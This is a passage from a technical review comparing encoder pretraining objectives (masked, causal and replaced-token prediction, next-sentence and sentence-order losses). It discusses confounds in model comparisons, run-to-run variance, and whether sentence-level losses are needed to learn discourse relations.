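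Boizard and colleagues then trained the same models on 10 billion tokens of masked prediction before fine-tuning, and scores on all the tasks rose above those of the original causal models. Gemma gained 0.8 points on XNLI and 9.0 on rating summaries, while Qwen gained 2.7 and 8.4. Access to later words is therefore not enough for every task, and training the network to use them helps. The lack of such training is probably also why Gisserot-Boukhlef's CLM models did poorly at question answering even with a bidirectional mask. However, Boizard and colleagues did not train a comparison model on another 10 billion tokens with CLM, so some of the improvement could come from the additional text.

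### A temporary switch to CLM

Touchent and de la Clergerie started with pretrained encoders and used CLM only temporarily while adapting them to medical text. For French, they trained ModernCamemBERT, which has ModernBERT's architecture, with CLM on 10 billion tokens. They then restored bidirectional attention and trained it with MLM on another billion. The baseline used the same data and number of tokens, but with MLM in both phases.

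The average F1 on eight French biomedical tasks, with nine fine-tuning seeds each, rose from 58.9 for the baseline to 61.6 with the detour. All eight scores improved, though by very different amounts. The score for assigning codes to cancer reports in one dataset rose from 64.9 to 71.0, while scores on the two named-entity tasks rose by 0.1 and 0.5 points. For a larger model, the average rose from 63.0 to 64.2.

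The English gains were smaller. The base model's average over 11 tasks rose from 77.3 to 77.8 with 10 billion tokens of CLM and from 77.7 to 78.0 with 50 billion, and the large model's rose from 77.9 to 78.7. In each case, the model trained with the detour scored higher on seven of the 11 tasks. Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that ModernBERT had less to gain because, unlike ModernCamemBERT, it had already learned from biomedical text. This is plausible but hard to check, because ModernBERT's training data is not public.

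### What the detour changes in the lower layers

To find out which layers the detour changed, Touchent and de la Clergerie compared the two French encoders' vectors layer by layer with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They divided the divergence at each layer by the divergence between two MLM runs that differed only in their random seeds. A ratio of 1 means that switching the objective changed a layer no more than switching the seed did.

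The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7 and close to 1 in the middle and upper layers. The overall divergence was only slightly above the seed-noise baseline because both kinds of training changed the upper layers a great deal, while the change specific to CLM was concentrated near the input. This CLM-specific change lasted through another 8 billion tokens of MLM, during which the overall divergence moved by only 0.6 points.

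Changing the vectors does not necessarily improve performance, so the team also froze groups of layers, keeping their parameters fixed during one phase of training.

| Training of the French base model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| No biomedical training | 56.7 |
| MLM throughout | 58.9 |
| CLM, then MLM | 61.6 |
| Same, layers 0–7 frozen during CLM | 59.3 |
| Same, layers 8–14 frozen during CLM | 61.2 |
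| Same, layers 0–7 frozen during the return to MLM | 61.2 |

Freezing the lower layers during CLM removed most of the benefit, while freezing the middle layers removed little. This is good evidence that the detour works partly by changing the lower layers. But adapting to medical vocabulary may require changes to these layers under any objective, so it would help to also test freezing them during MLM training. If that also lowered the score by two points, the result would be weaker evidence of an effect specific to CLM.

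Copying layers from the encoder with the detour into the MLM baseline did not trace the benefit to any one group of layers. On a task of classifying clinical cases, a linear probe scored 39.9 on the detour encoder and 32.8 on the baseline. Copying layers 0 to 7 lowered the baseline's score to 31.9, copying the middle layers raised it to 35.3, about a third of the gap, and copying the upper layers gave 32.4. This is compatible with the freezing results, because upper layers that developed alongside one set of lower layers may not work well with another.

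Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the changes to CLM's denser training signal. But the detour through CLM also changes the attention mask and removes [MASK] from the input, and their experiments do not separate these effects. A detour through replaced-token detection would help separate the effect of the denser signal from that of the attention mask, since it also trains on every token but keeps attention bidirectional.

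They also tested whether denser training helps an encoder keep track of details in long documents. They inserted a medical fact into a document of 512 to 8,192 tokens and trained a probe on the [CLS] vector to tell whether a given fact was present. The detour encoder averaged 62.2 per cent accuracy and the MLM baseline 51.6, compared with 50 for guessing. The baseline's accuracy fell from 57 per cent on the shortest documents to 43 on the longest.

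Guessing could easily produce an accuracy of 43 per cent, because the test set contained only about 225 pairs, or 45 for each document length if they were spread evenly. The score therefore doesn't show that the encoder had learned something backwards. The baseline's probe essentially failed on long documents, but it was trained on about 1,000 pairs for three epochs and could have failed even if the fact were recoverable. The detour encoder's overall lead is more convincing than the scores at any one length, but even its 62 per cent is weak for a yes-or-no question.

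## Separating the objective from data and architecture

Most comparisons of encoders use released models, which almost never differ only in their objective. If one encoder has a sentence-level loss and another was trained on ten times as much text, either difference could explain a gap between their scores, so the amount of text confounds the comparison of objectives.

When an encoder outperforms another despite having less training text and fewer parameters, the difference is hard to explain by text or size, so the comparison can still tell us something about the objective. We can learn little about the objective from a comparison in which the better encoder had more of both.

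### The usual pairs

The table lists the main differences between the models researchers most often compare, with the first model's value before the slash. Models are base-size unless noted otherwise.

| Pair | Objective | Text and training | Vocabulary and input | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT / RoBERTa | MLM + NSP / MLM | 16GB / 160GB; 1M updates of 256 sequences / 500,000 of about 8,000 (large) | 30,000 / 50,000 entries; segment pairs, mostly short / long packed text | same layout |
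| BERT / ALBERT | MLM + NSP / MLM + SOP | 1M updates of 256 / 125,000 of 4,096; different optimisers | 30,000 entries each, from different tokenizers; masks on single tokens / runs of up to three words | separate layers / one shared set of parameters |
| BERT / public ELECTRA | MLM + NSP / RTD | 3.3B / 33B tokens of text; 1M / 4M updates | mostly [MASK] / generator's tokens at chosen positions | same layout, plus a generator in training |
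| DeBERTa / DeBERTaV3 | MLM / RTD | 78GB / 160GB | 50,000 / 128,000 entries | same layers; V3 adds a generator and shares token vectors differently |
| BART / RoBERTa | denoising / MLM | 160GB each | masked spans and shuffled sentences / masked tokens | 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers / 12 encoder layers |
| GPT-2 / BERT | CLM / MLM + NSP | 40GB of web pages / 16GB of books and Wikipedia | 50,000 / 30,000 entries; plain text / segment pairs | causal / bidirectional mask |

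Liu and colleagues developed RoBERTa by changing BERT's training setup in stages, so their results for the large model show roughly which changes improved performance.

| Large model | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa's recipe on BERT's text, 100,000 updates | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| Same, on 160GB | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| Same, 300,000 updates | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| Same, 500,000 updates | 90.2 | 89.4 |

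RoBERTa scored 3.6 points higher than BERT on MNLI. The first stage of changes added 2.4 points, extra text added 0.3 and longer training added 0.9. The first stage removed next-sentence prediction (NSP), but it also introduced continuous input, a new vocabulary, larger batches and about three times as many training sequences as BERT processed. When input formats were tested on base-size models, removing NSP and changing the input together added only 0.7 points.

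When Liu and colleagues kept the number of passes over the text constant, increasing the batch from 256 to about 2,000 sequences raised MNLI accuracy from 84.7 to 85.2. Because RoBERTa and BERT differ in batch size as well as objective, comparing them shows that MLM without NSP can produce a much better encoder than BERT, but not what NSP contributed.

BERT-base has nine times as many parameters as ALBERT-base. ALBERT also starts from token vectors of 128 numbers instead of 768. In Lan and colleagues' standard setup, it trains on twice as many sequences as the original BERT. The training text depends on the version. Lan and colleagues trained their baseline models on the same 16GB of text as BERT, while Di Liello describes ALBERT as trained on more data than BERT.

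Parameter sharing can also distort layer-by-layer comparisons. Lan and colleagues found that vectors change much more smoothly from layer to layer in ALBERT-large than in BERT-large, so if a probe peaks at different depths in the two models, sharing could be the reason. ALBERT-base's small size is probably a handicap. If it still clearly outperformed BERT-base on a test of sentence order, that would be some evidence for SOP, though longer training could also help explain the result. A worse score would be much harder to interpret because the model's size could explain it.

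**BERT and ELECTRA.** On the GLUE test set, Clark and colleagues report 80.9 for BERT-Base, 83.5 for ELECTRA-Base trained on the same text, and 85.7 for ELECTRA-Base++, the version that researchers usually download. Nearly half of the 4.8-point gap between BERT-Base and ELECTRA-Base++ therefore appeared when the team trained ELECTRA for longer on more text. On SQuAD, ELECTRA also uses a more elaborate question-answering head than BERT, so the published scores reflect that difference too.

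Clark and colleagues' own runs are much better evidence about RTD because they trained BERT and ELECTRA on the same text with the same computation, and without NSP. ELECTRA's lead still depends on the baseline. It averaged 89.0 on GLUE, 1.8 points above their large BERT (87.2) but only 1.1 above a RoBERTa trained with slightly less computation (87.9). Clark and colleagues suggest that their models might benefit from more tuning or from RoBERTa's training text.

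The scores of the released DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3 models show only that V3's recipe as a whole works better. The ablation in He, Gao and Chen's DeBERTaV3 paper is far more informative about replaced token detection (RTD), even though it doesn't correct for the generator's extra computation.

**BART and RoBERTa.** Both models were trained on 160GB of text, so this pair avoids the most obvious confound in the others, a difference in the amount of training data. But BART-base has six encoder layers and RoBERTa-base has twelve, so a probe on layer 6 tests the end of BART's encoder and the middle of RoBERTa's. BART also has a decoder that helps reconstruct the text. If BART's encoder did better on a discourse test, extra depth could not be the reason, but the decoder's influence on training could be. We also wouldn't know which of BART's corruptions helped.

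Comparing GPT-2 with BERT shows how two complete training recipes differ, but it shows almost nothing about CLM itself. OpenAI's first GPT is a closer match because BERT-base has the same dimensions. Devlin and colleagues report MNLI scores of 82.1 for GPT and 84.6 for BERT-base. However, Clark and colleagues estimate that BERT used 1.6 times as much training computation, and BERT was also trained with NSP. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison by training CLM and MLM models with the same architecture on the same text in the same order.

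### What equal training means

Researchers who train their own models still have to decide how much training each objective should get. They can give every model the same number of tokens, the same amount of computation or the same number of labelled positions, and each choice favours a different objective.

BERT-base's one million updates, each on 256 sequences, would cover 131 billion tokens if every sequence had the full 512. MLM would provide 77 labels per sequence, or about 20 billion in total, while CLM and RTD would provide about 131 billion.

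Computation is harder to compare. Clark and colleagues gave BERT-Base a million updates and ELECTRA-Base 766,000, which they count as equal computation. By that count, each ELECTRA update uses 31 per cent more computation than a BERT update, because the generator must run too. The same calculation gives 16 per cent for the large model and about 45 per cent for the small one.

CLM also takes more compute than MLM, because it calculates a probability for every vocabulary entry at 511 positions instead of 77. With a vocabulary of 30,000, each prediction takes about 23 million multiplications. The parameters in the 12 layers add another 85 million per token. A CLM update takes 1.16 times the compute of an MLM update by a rough count in the style of Clark and colleagues, ignoring any saving from the causal mask.

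The table compares each objective with the MLM run of a million updates. For RTD it counts only the discriminator's labels.

| Run | Tokens read | Labels | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLM, reference run | 131B | 20B | 1.00 |
| CLM, equal tokens | 131B | 131B | 1.16 |
| RTD, equal tokens | 131B | 131B | 1.31 |
| CLM, equal computation | 113B | 113B | 1.00 |
| RTD, equal computation | 100B | 100B | 1.00 |
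| CLM, equal labels | 20B | 20B | 0.17 |
| RTD, equal labels | 20B | 20B | 0.20 |

When the objectives are trained on the same number of tokens, RTD uses the most computation and MLM the least. With equal computation, MLM processes the most text, while CLM has the most labels. With equal labels, MLM processes more than six times as much text as either of the others and uses at least five times as much computation. A researcher could therefore change which objective performs best by choosing which of these quantities to hold equal, without changing any of the models' designs.

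Comparing objectives on equal numbers of tokens is the natural choice for studying what they can extract from a given text, and comparing them with equal computation is the natural choice for deciding how to spend a budget. Comparing them with equal numbers of labels helps test whether an objective works better just because it makes more predictions. But this doesn't equalise the information in the labels, because a choice between "original" and "replaced" counts the same as a choice among 30,000 words.

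How computation is counted also matters. Clark and colleagues count looking up a token's vector as a full multiplication by the vocabulary matrix. In a rough count for the base model, these lookups make up more than half of the generator's computation. If they were not counted, an ELECTRA update would take only about 13 per cent more computation than a BERT update, so ELECTRA could have had more updates for the same total. The convention probably put ELECTRA at a disadvantage in their comparison. Comparing training hours on real hardware can produce a different result again, because some architectures have faster software than others.

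### Variation between runs

Two encoders can differ by chance even if they share an objective, training text and architecture. To measure this variation, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base 25 times for *The MultiBERTs*, changing only the starting parameters and the order of the examples. They then fine-tuned each encoder five times per GLUE task.

Changing the pre-training run had a modest effect on ordinary test questions. Two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained encoder gave the same answer to 93.6 per cent of MNLI questions, compared with 90.1 per cent for two models from different encoders. The gap was wider on HANS, a test built to catch models that judge entailment by shared words. On its non-entailment examples, agreement was 88.3 per cent for models from the same encoder and 81.9 per cent for models from different encoders, and accuracy varied by nearly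 20 points depending on the pre-training run.

Sellam and colleagues also found variation in the encoders' frozen vectors. They trained small coreference classifiers on these vectors and measured how strongly the classifiers' decisions about pronouns and occupations correlated with real gender statistics. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 encoders, although overall accuracy stayed near 63 per cent.

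They then trained 25 more classifiers on each of two encoders. The correlations averaged 0.37 for one and 0.57 for the other, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009). If only one of these encoders had been trained with NSP, a researcher could easily have credited the difference to NSP. Repeating the probe or the fine-tuning doesn't solve this problem, because every repetition starts from the same two encoders.

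The original BERT is also an awkward baseline. It did worse than all 25 reruns on SQuAD and better than all of them on a GLUE task about duplicate questions. On SQuAD 2.0, the reruns' average was 1.9 to 2.9 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval). The reruns trained for twice as many updates and used full-length sequences throughout, so the differences may not be due to chance alone. Models trained for the original million updates matched BERT on SQuAD but fell behind on GLUE. An encoder that beats the released BERT by two points on SQuAD may therefore be no better than another run of a similar recipe.

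To account for this variation, Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap. It draws a random sample of pre-training runs and a random sample of test examples, both with replacement, and calculates the difference between the two methods. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the difference depends on the particular runs and examples. The p-value is the share of samples in which the supposedly better method does not outperform the other.

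Ignoring chance variation in either the runs or the examples can give false confidence. When Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias, they got p = 0.005 by resampling only the runs and p = 0.053 by resampling only the examples. Resampling both gave p = 0.132, which is too weak to establish a difference.

A comparison can be more precise if both methods start from the same pre-trained encoders, because they then share some of the chance variation. Touchent and de la Clergerie did this when they continued training one encoder with CLM and with MLM. Their result still depends on that encoder, so a stronger version would repeat the experiment from several encoders. Most comparisons of objectives can't use this method because they concern training from scratch.

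### How many runs are enough

The number of runs required depends on how much scores vary and how small a difference matters. For two objectives with equally variable scores, a standard approximation is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where n is the number of pre-training runs for each objective, σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

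Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 0.5 points, so n = 3.92 / δ². Detecting a difference of 0.9 points, SOP's average lead over NSP in ALBERT's experiment, takes 3.92 / 0.81 = 4.8, or about five runs per objective. Six would be safer, because so few runs give an uncertain estimate of σ. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points, SOP's lead over plain MLM in Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz's comparison, takes 3.92 / 0.09 = 43.6, or about 44 runs per objective.

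Sellam and colleagues estimate 1,728 TPU-hours for each of their pre-training runs. At that rate, two sets of five runs would take about 17,000 TPU-hours, and two sets of 44 would take about 152,000. Few teams would use that much compute to settle a difference of 0.3 points.

A study needs far fewer runs when scores vary less. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz found a standard deviation of about 0.2 for the GLUE average, and at that level seven runs per objective would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 points. Averages over many tasks tend to vary less than scores on one small dataset, so a study of a single discourse task may need many more runs. With one run per objective and σ = 0.5, the true difference would have to be about two points for the same power, even if the researcher already knew σ.

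### The same text with different designs

Antoun and colleagues compared ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3 without the confound of different training data. They trained a French ModernBERT on the text their group had already used for two other encoders, one with DeBERTaV3's design and one with RoBERTa's. *CamemBERT 2.0* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2024) describes those two models. All three use the same tokenizer. The table gives approximate training amounts for the main phase. The question-answering test is a French counterpart of SQuAD.

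| | RoBERTa design | ModernBERT | DeBERTaV3 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | MLM, 40% masked | MLM, 30% masked | RTD |
| Tokens read | 825B | 1,000B | 275B |
| Labelled positions | 330B | 300B | 275B |
| GPU-hours | 2,100 | 1,300 | 2,700 |
| XNLI | 81.8 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Question answering (F1) | 80.4 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
| Named entities (F1) | 92.0 | 92.0 | 93.4 |

DeBERTaV3 scored highest on all five tasks in the study, including two not shown here, although it was trained on about a quarter as much text as ModernBERT. Its training took about twice as many GPU-hours. Antoun and colleagues attribute much of that difference in speed to software optimisations that DeBERTa's code lacked. The three models had similar numbers of labelled positions, so having more labels can't explain DeBERTaV3's lead.

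This comparison holds the text constant but varies both the objective and the architecture. DeBERTaV3 combines RTD with separate vectors for content and position, while ModernBERT combines MLM with a different attention design. Antoun and colleagues suggest that DeBERTa's separate position vectors help with named entities, but RTD could be responsible. Training ModernBERT with RTD and the DeBERTa design with MLM on this text would distinguish between the two explanations. He, Gao and Chen's English ablation makes it likely that RTD accounts for a good part of DeBERTaV3's lead.

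Antoun and colleagues also trained ModernBERT on a larger, more carefully filtered dataset. Its XNLI score rose by 0.4 points and its question-answering F1 fell by 0.2, so changing the training text mattered less than changing the model's design. They averaged five fine-tuning runs for each score but apparently pre-trained each model only once, so differences this small are unreliable.

The effect of a design may also depend on the amount of training text. An earlier pair of French encoders, also with the RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 designs, were trained on 32 billion tokens and scored almost the same on XNLI, 81.95 and 82.00. With the newer collection of 275 billion tokens, the RoBERTa design scored 81.75 and the DeBERTaV3 design scored 84.82. The newer models also had a different tokenizer and longer input, so the extra text may not be the only cause. Still, the choice of objective could make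 no difference on a small collection but a large difference on a bigger one, and a comparison at one size would miss this.

### An experiment for sentence-level losses

Testing a sentence-level loss requires a stricter design, because NSP and SOP each use their own kind of input. A fair experiment would train five versions of one encoder on the same documents, with the same MLM loss, architecture, vocabulary and sequence length. The scores in this table are invented to show how the comparisons work.

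| Input | Sentence-level loss | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| NSP pairs | on | 79.0 |
| NSP pairs | off | 78.0 |
| SOP pairs | on | 80.5 |
| SOP pairs | off | 79.5 |
| Continuous text from one document | none | 80.0 |

In this example, each loss adds exactly one point when the input stays the same, but NSP's input lowers the score because its pairs often join unrelated texts. A researcher who compares NSP with continuous text, as Liu and colleagues did, would see a one-point drop and conclude that the NSP loss does harm. A researcher who compares NSP with SOP would see a 1.5-point lead for SOP and might conclude that its label is more useful for training, even though the whole lead would come from the input.

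An experiment that removes only the sentence-level loss must therefore keep the paired input. Switching to continuous text would also change the MLM task by giving masked words more usable context. The experiment should use the same pairs, separators, segment vectors and masked positions, and multiply the sentence-level loss by zero. SOP needs its own version of this control because half of its pairs are in the wrong order. Training on these pairs might make masked words harder to predict, or might teach the encoder something about order even without the label.

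All five versions in this experiment can have the same number of tokens and nearly the same computation and number of labels, so it hardly matters which of these is equalised. A sentence-level loss adds only one label to the 77 that MLM produces for a full sequence, and its classifier takes almost no computation. To compare the versions' frozen vectors, a researcher should average the token vectors, since only two versions have a loss that directly trains [CLS].

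Training each version five times would make 25 runs, as many as Sellam and colleagues trained, and would take about 43,000 TPU-hours if each run lasted two million updates, as theirs did. If σ is 0.5, that is roughly enough runs to detect an effect of 0.9 points for either loss. Testing whether the SOP loss helps more than the NSP loss would take twice as many runs for the same precision, because that comparison combines the noise from four versions instead of two.

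Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz trained four of these five versions, though with short sequences and mostly one run each. They did not train a model on SOP pairs without the SOP loss, so their results can't separate the benefit of the SOP label from the benefit of drawing both segments from one document.

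## What discourse information is, and the argument that it needs a sentence-level objective

Developers gave BERT and ALBERT sentence-level losses to make them represent how sentences relate to one another. Whether an encoder needs such a loss depends on what counts as a relation between sentences and how much the encoder already learns about these relations by predicting words.

A discourse is a group of sentences that belong together, such as a news article or a conversation. *Discourse Coherence* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines "coherence" as the relationship between sentences that makes a discourse more than a random collection. In one of its examples, Jane takes a train from Paris to Istanbul. The sentence "She had to attend a conference" would then give a reason for the trip, but after "She likes spinach" the reader looks for a connection and finds none.

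Discourse information is information about such connections, including order, cause, contrast and relative importance. It is easy to confuse with topic, word overlap and sentence meaning, which often accompany it. Consider this passage:

"The storm closed the airport. We took the night train to Vienna. The carriage had no heating. However, everyone slept well."

A text's topic doesn't determine how its sentences relate. Reversing the four sentences would leave the topic unchanged but make the story hard to follow. Word overlap is also a poor guide to these relations. The first two sentences share no content words, yet the first explains the second. "The airport has two runways" and "The airport has a chapel" share most of their words, but neither explains the other. A sentence's meaning doesn't determine its role either. "The carriage had no heating" means the same thing before "Nobody slept"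 as before "However, everyone slept well", but it gives a cause in the first case and an obstacle that turned out not to matter in the second.

Discourse information overlaps with sentence meaning and with topic. Readers need sentence meaning to work out how sentences are related, because they have to know, for example, that cold keeps people awake. Jurafsky and Martin also count a shared topic as one source of coherence. On that broad definition, an encoder clearly learns discourse information from NSP, but it also does from MLM, because "train" helps it predict "carriage". Whether discourse information needs a sentence-level objective is therefore only an interesting question if discourse information means more than topic.

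Discourse relations can also hold within a sentence, as in "Nobody slept because the carriage had no heating". The Linguistic Data Consortium reports that version 3.0 of the Penn Discourse Treebank added about 13,000 relations, about 10,000 of them within single sentences. An encoder can therefore learn about cause and contrast even from isolated sentences.

### Two annotation schemes

Most tests of discourse information use one of two annotation schemes. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) represents a whole text as a tree. Its leaves are elementary discourse units (roughly clauses), and labelled relations join them into larger and larger spans. *Annotation Guidelines for Rhetorical Structure* counts about 25 relations in the theory. In most of them, one span is the nucleus, which is more central to the writer's purpose, and the other is the satellite, which supports it. In others, such as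 lists, both spans are nuclei.

The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) labels relations between pairs of text spans, called arguments, without building a tree. Its annotators looked for connectives, words such as "because" and "however" that signal a relation, and marked the two arguments each one joins. Relations marked this way are called explicit. Where neighbouring sentences had no connective, the annotators inserted the one that fitted best and labelled the relation implicit. The labels fall into four classes: temporal, contingency (which includes cause), comparison (which includes contrast and concession) and expansion.

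The passage about the train could be annotated as follows, with its sentences numbered from 1 to 4.

| Sentences | Penn Discourse Treebank | Rhetorical Structure Theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | implicit "so"; contingency | cause: 2 is the nucleus, 1 the satellite |
| 2 and 3 | implicit "and"; expansion | no direct relation; 3 and 4 together elaborate on 1 and 2 |
| 3 and 4 | explicit "however"; comparison | concession: 4 is the nucleus, 3 the satellite |

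Following the nuclei down from the top of the RST tree leads to "We took the night train to Vienna", a fair one-line summary. The PDTB annotation does not rank parts of the text this way. Another analyst could draw a different tree, because RST relations depend on what the writer seems to have intended. The RST site's *Relation Definitions* makes this explicit by stating every condition as something the analyst finds plausible.

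Jurafsky and Martin report that the main RST corpus contains 385 documents, and that the PDTB has about 18,000 explicit and 16,000 implicit relations. Explicit relations are an easy test. *Let's be explicit about that* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2021) cites earlier work that identified the relation with over 94 per cent accuracy from the connective alone, though some connectives are ambiguous, such as "since", which can be causal or temporal. Implicit relations are a harder test because a classifier has to rely on the content of the two arguments.

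Individual words can provide clues even to implicit relations. *A Survey of Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Xiang and Wang, 2022) gives the example of "rain" in one argument and "wet" in the other, which together suggest a cause. A classifier could learn this association without representing what happened.

### The argument in premises

The case for sentence-level objectives rests on three premises:

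1. An encoder can solve a sentence-level task only by relating sentences to one another.
2. An encoder can solve a token-level task without doing so.
3. An encoder keeps the information its loss rewards and little else.

If all three premises were true, only sentence-level training would produce discourse information. Researchers have defended parts of this argument more often than the whole. Devlin and colleagues added NSP because, they argued, language modelling does not directly capture relations between sentences, which is close to the second premise.

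Shi and Demberg (2019), in *Next Sentence Prediction helps Implicit Discourse Relation Classification within and across Domains*, make a fuller case for NSP. They argue that classifying an implicit relation requires knowing what typically causes, follows or contrasts with an event, and that there is far too little labelled data to teach this. NSP trains BERT on a very large number of sentence pairs, so they expect it to learn what a typical next sentence looks like. They conclude that BERT's vectors contain "discourse expectations".

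This conclusion depends on the first premise, because it assumes that BERT uses such expectations to solve NSP. Shi and Demberg also report better results from continuing BERT's training with NSP than without it, but both versions started from a BERT that had already learned NSP.

Lan and colleagues agree that encoders should model relations between sentences, but they argue that a model can solve NSP from topic alone. That amounts to rejecting the first premise for NSP, though their case for SOP still needs the premise to hold for SOP.

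Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021), in *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, come closest to defending the second premise with data. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and suggest that predicting words may not be enough for a model to learn subtle reasoning about connectives. They do not claim that a sentence-level loss is the only remedy.

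### Shortcuts in sentence-level tasks

In the earlier NSP example about the night train and the tomatoes, a classifier can judge the pair from topic words. SOP has shortcuts too. A classifier can order "The airport opened in 1962" and "The airport closed in 1998" by putting the smaller year first, without using the fact that an airport has to open before it can close. This requires comparing the sentences, but very little discourse information.

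Some researchers train encoders to predict the connective that joined two sentences, which seems a purer test of discourse. Nie, Bennett and Goodman (2017) argue in *DisSent* that predicting the connective requires understanding the full meaning of both sentences. In their examples, "because" joins "She's late to class" and "she missed the bus", while "but" joins "She's good at soccer" and "she missed the goal".

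In *Mining Discourse Markers for Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning* (2019), Sileo, Van De Cruys and colleagues tested how well a classifier could predict the missing discourse marker between two sentences without relating them to each other. The classifier added up evidence from individual words and short phrases in each sentence. It picked the right marker 21.9 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for always choosing the most common one. They then replaced each second sentence with one from an unrelated pair that had the same marker, and trained and tested the classifier again. Accuracy rose to 24.8 per cent, so the classifier was evidently using clues in each sentence separately, such as "secondly" in the first sentence when the missing marker was "thirdly".

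Sileo and colleagues also trained sentence encoders on these mismatched pairs. On other tasks, including implicit relations, these encoders did almost as well as encoders trained on the real pairs. The encoders were recurrent networks, but the shortcuts come from the task, so a transformer could use them too.

Shortcuts only partly solve the task of predicting connectives. When Nie and colleagues tested models on five common connectives, averaged word vectors gave 52.5 per cent accuracy, short word sequences 63.3 per cent and a fine-tuned BERT 86.1 per cent. Some of BERT's lead may come from representing each clause better, but some probably comes from relating the two clauses.

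The first premise is therefore false as stated, though a well-designed task can still reward a model for relating sentences to each other. ALBERT's high accuracy on SOP would be easier to interpret if someone had trained a classifier on dates, names and pronouns alone for comparison.

### Masked words that depend on other sentences

In MLM, an encoder sometimes has to relate sentences to predict a single word. Each line below hides one.

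| Text | Hidden word | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The carriage had no heating. [MASK], everyone slept well. | However | If the carriage had been warm, "So" would fit better. |
| Nobody slept [MASK] the carriage had no heating. | because | If everyone had slept, "although" would fit better. |
| Maria met us at the station. [MASK] had brought blankets. | She | If Peter had met them, "He" would fit better. |

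Suppose one encoder reads only the second sentence of the first example and gives "However" a probability of 0.3, while another relates that sentence to the cold carriage and gives it 0.8. The loss is 1.20 for the first encoder and 0.22 for the second. Looking back one sentence similarly lowers the loss on the pronoun, since nothing after the mask shows who brought the blankets.

Such cases are common enough to matter. The PDTB contains about 18,000 explicit connectives in a little over a million words. At that rate, a sequence of 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, would contain about seven. MLM selects 15 per cent of tokens, so the model would have to predict about one connective per sequence, and SOP also provides one label per sequence. Pronouns and repeated names add to the number of such predictions in MLM.

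Many of these words are predictable from their own sentence, and the connective is only one of about 77 predictions in the sequence, so an encoder could reach a fairly low loss while handling connectives badly. That version of the second premise is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that MLM provides no reason to relate sentences.

### How well masked models predict connectives

Pandia and colleagues tested what encoders learn from this reward. They hid the connective in 17,476 PDTB examples and, without fine-tuning the encoders, compared the probabilities each one gave to 66 single-word connectives. An encoder was correct if it gave the original connective the highest probability. The last column of the table comes from a separate test with 30 pairs of short texts. All figures are percentages.

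| Model | All connectives | Conjunction ("and", "also") | Concession ("but", "however") | Result ("so", "therefore") | Both texts in a controlled pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 47 | 73 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| BERT-large | 51 | 74 | 25 | 24 | 3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 61 | 76 | 43 | 30 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 66 | 79 | 51 | 34 | 10 |
| ALBERT-base | 42 | 42 | 37 | 9 | 0 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 57 | 59 | 46 | 29 | 30 |

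RoBERTa has no sentence-level loss, yet it predicts connectives best overall, so encoders don't seem to need such a loss to choose connectives. This doesn't show that NSP is useless, because RoBERTa was also trained on ten times as much text as BERT.

The overall scores overstate how well the encoders capture discourse relations. BERT and RoBERTa often predict "and", which fits many contexts and raises their scores on conjunction. They do much worse on result relations, which require identifying that one event led to another.

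Such defaults don't work on the controlled pairs. In one pair, Mr Brown needs both glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. "Therefore" fits if he then heads for the optician, and "however" fits if he heads for the shoe shop. An encoder has to choose the right kind of connective in both versions. Most encoders scored close to zero because they preferred the same connective each time.

Pandia and colleagues put chance at about 25 per cent, which is right for a model that guesses independently on each text. A model that always prefers the same connective scores zero, so a score of zero doesn't mean the model is worse than guessing. The test can also miss weak sensitivity. If moving Mr Brown to the shoe shop raised the probability of "however" from 0.1 to 0.4, but "therefore" stayed ahead, the encoder would still fail. The change in probability would be a better measure.

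ALBERT-xxlarge was the only model to score above 25 per cent, and Pandia and colleagues speculate that SOP may have helped the ALBERT models. The evidence for this is weak. ALBERT-xxlarge got nine of 30 pairs right (30 per cent), when random guessing would get seven or eight. The three smaller ALBERT models were also trained on SOP, but they scored between 0 and 7 per cent.

### Connectives that the writer left out

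Kurfalı and Östling set a harder task by placing [MASK] between the arguments of implicit relations, where the writer had used no connective. Each language model filled the mask with one of 65 single-word connectives. An ordinary MLM head fills one position at a time, so it cannot produce a two-word connective such as "for instance", as *Annotation-Inspired Implicit Discourse Relation Classification with Auxiliary Discourse Connective Generation* (2023) points out. A classifier trained only on explicit relations then used the arguments and the chosen connective to assign one of the four PDTB classes.

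| Source of the connective | Same connective as annotators (%) | Relation class (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "but" | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| BERT-large, uncased | 16.4 | 39.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 17.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 14.4 | 41.1 |
| The annotators | 100 | 88.7 |

A BERT fine-tuned on labelled implicit relations had an F1 score of 59.2. Always choosing the most common class scored 17.4, because this F1 gives all four classes equal weight. The models rarely predicted the exact connective the annotators chose, but several connectives often fit the same gap.

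RoBERTa and GPT-2 did about as well as BERT-large, although neither was trained with a sentence-level loss. The three models are hard to rank because they were trained on different text. That difference matters less for the claim that a sentence-level loss is necessary, since one model that succeeds without such a loss is enough to refute the claim.

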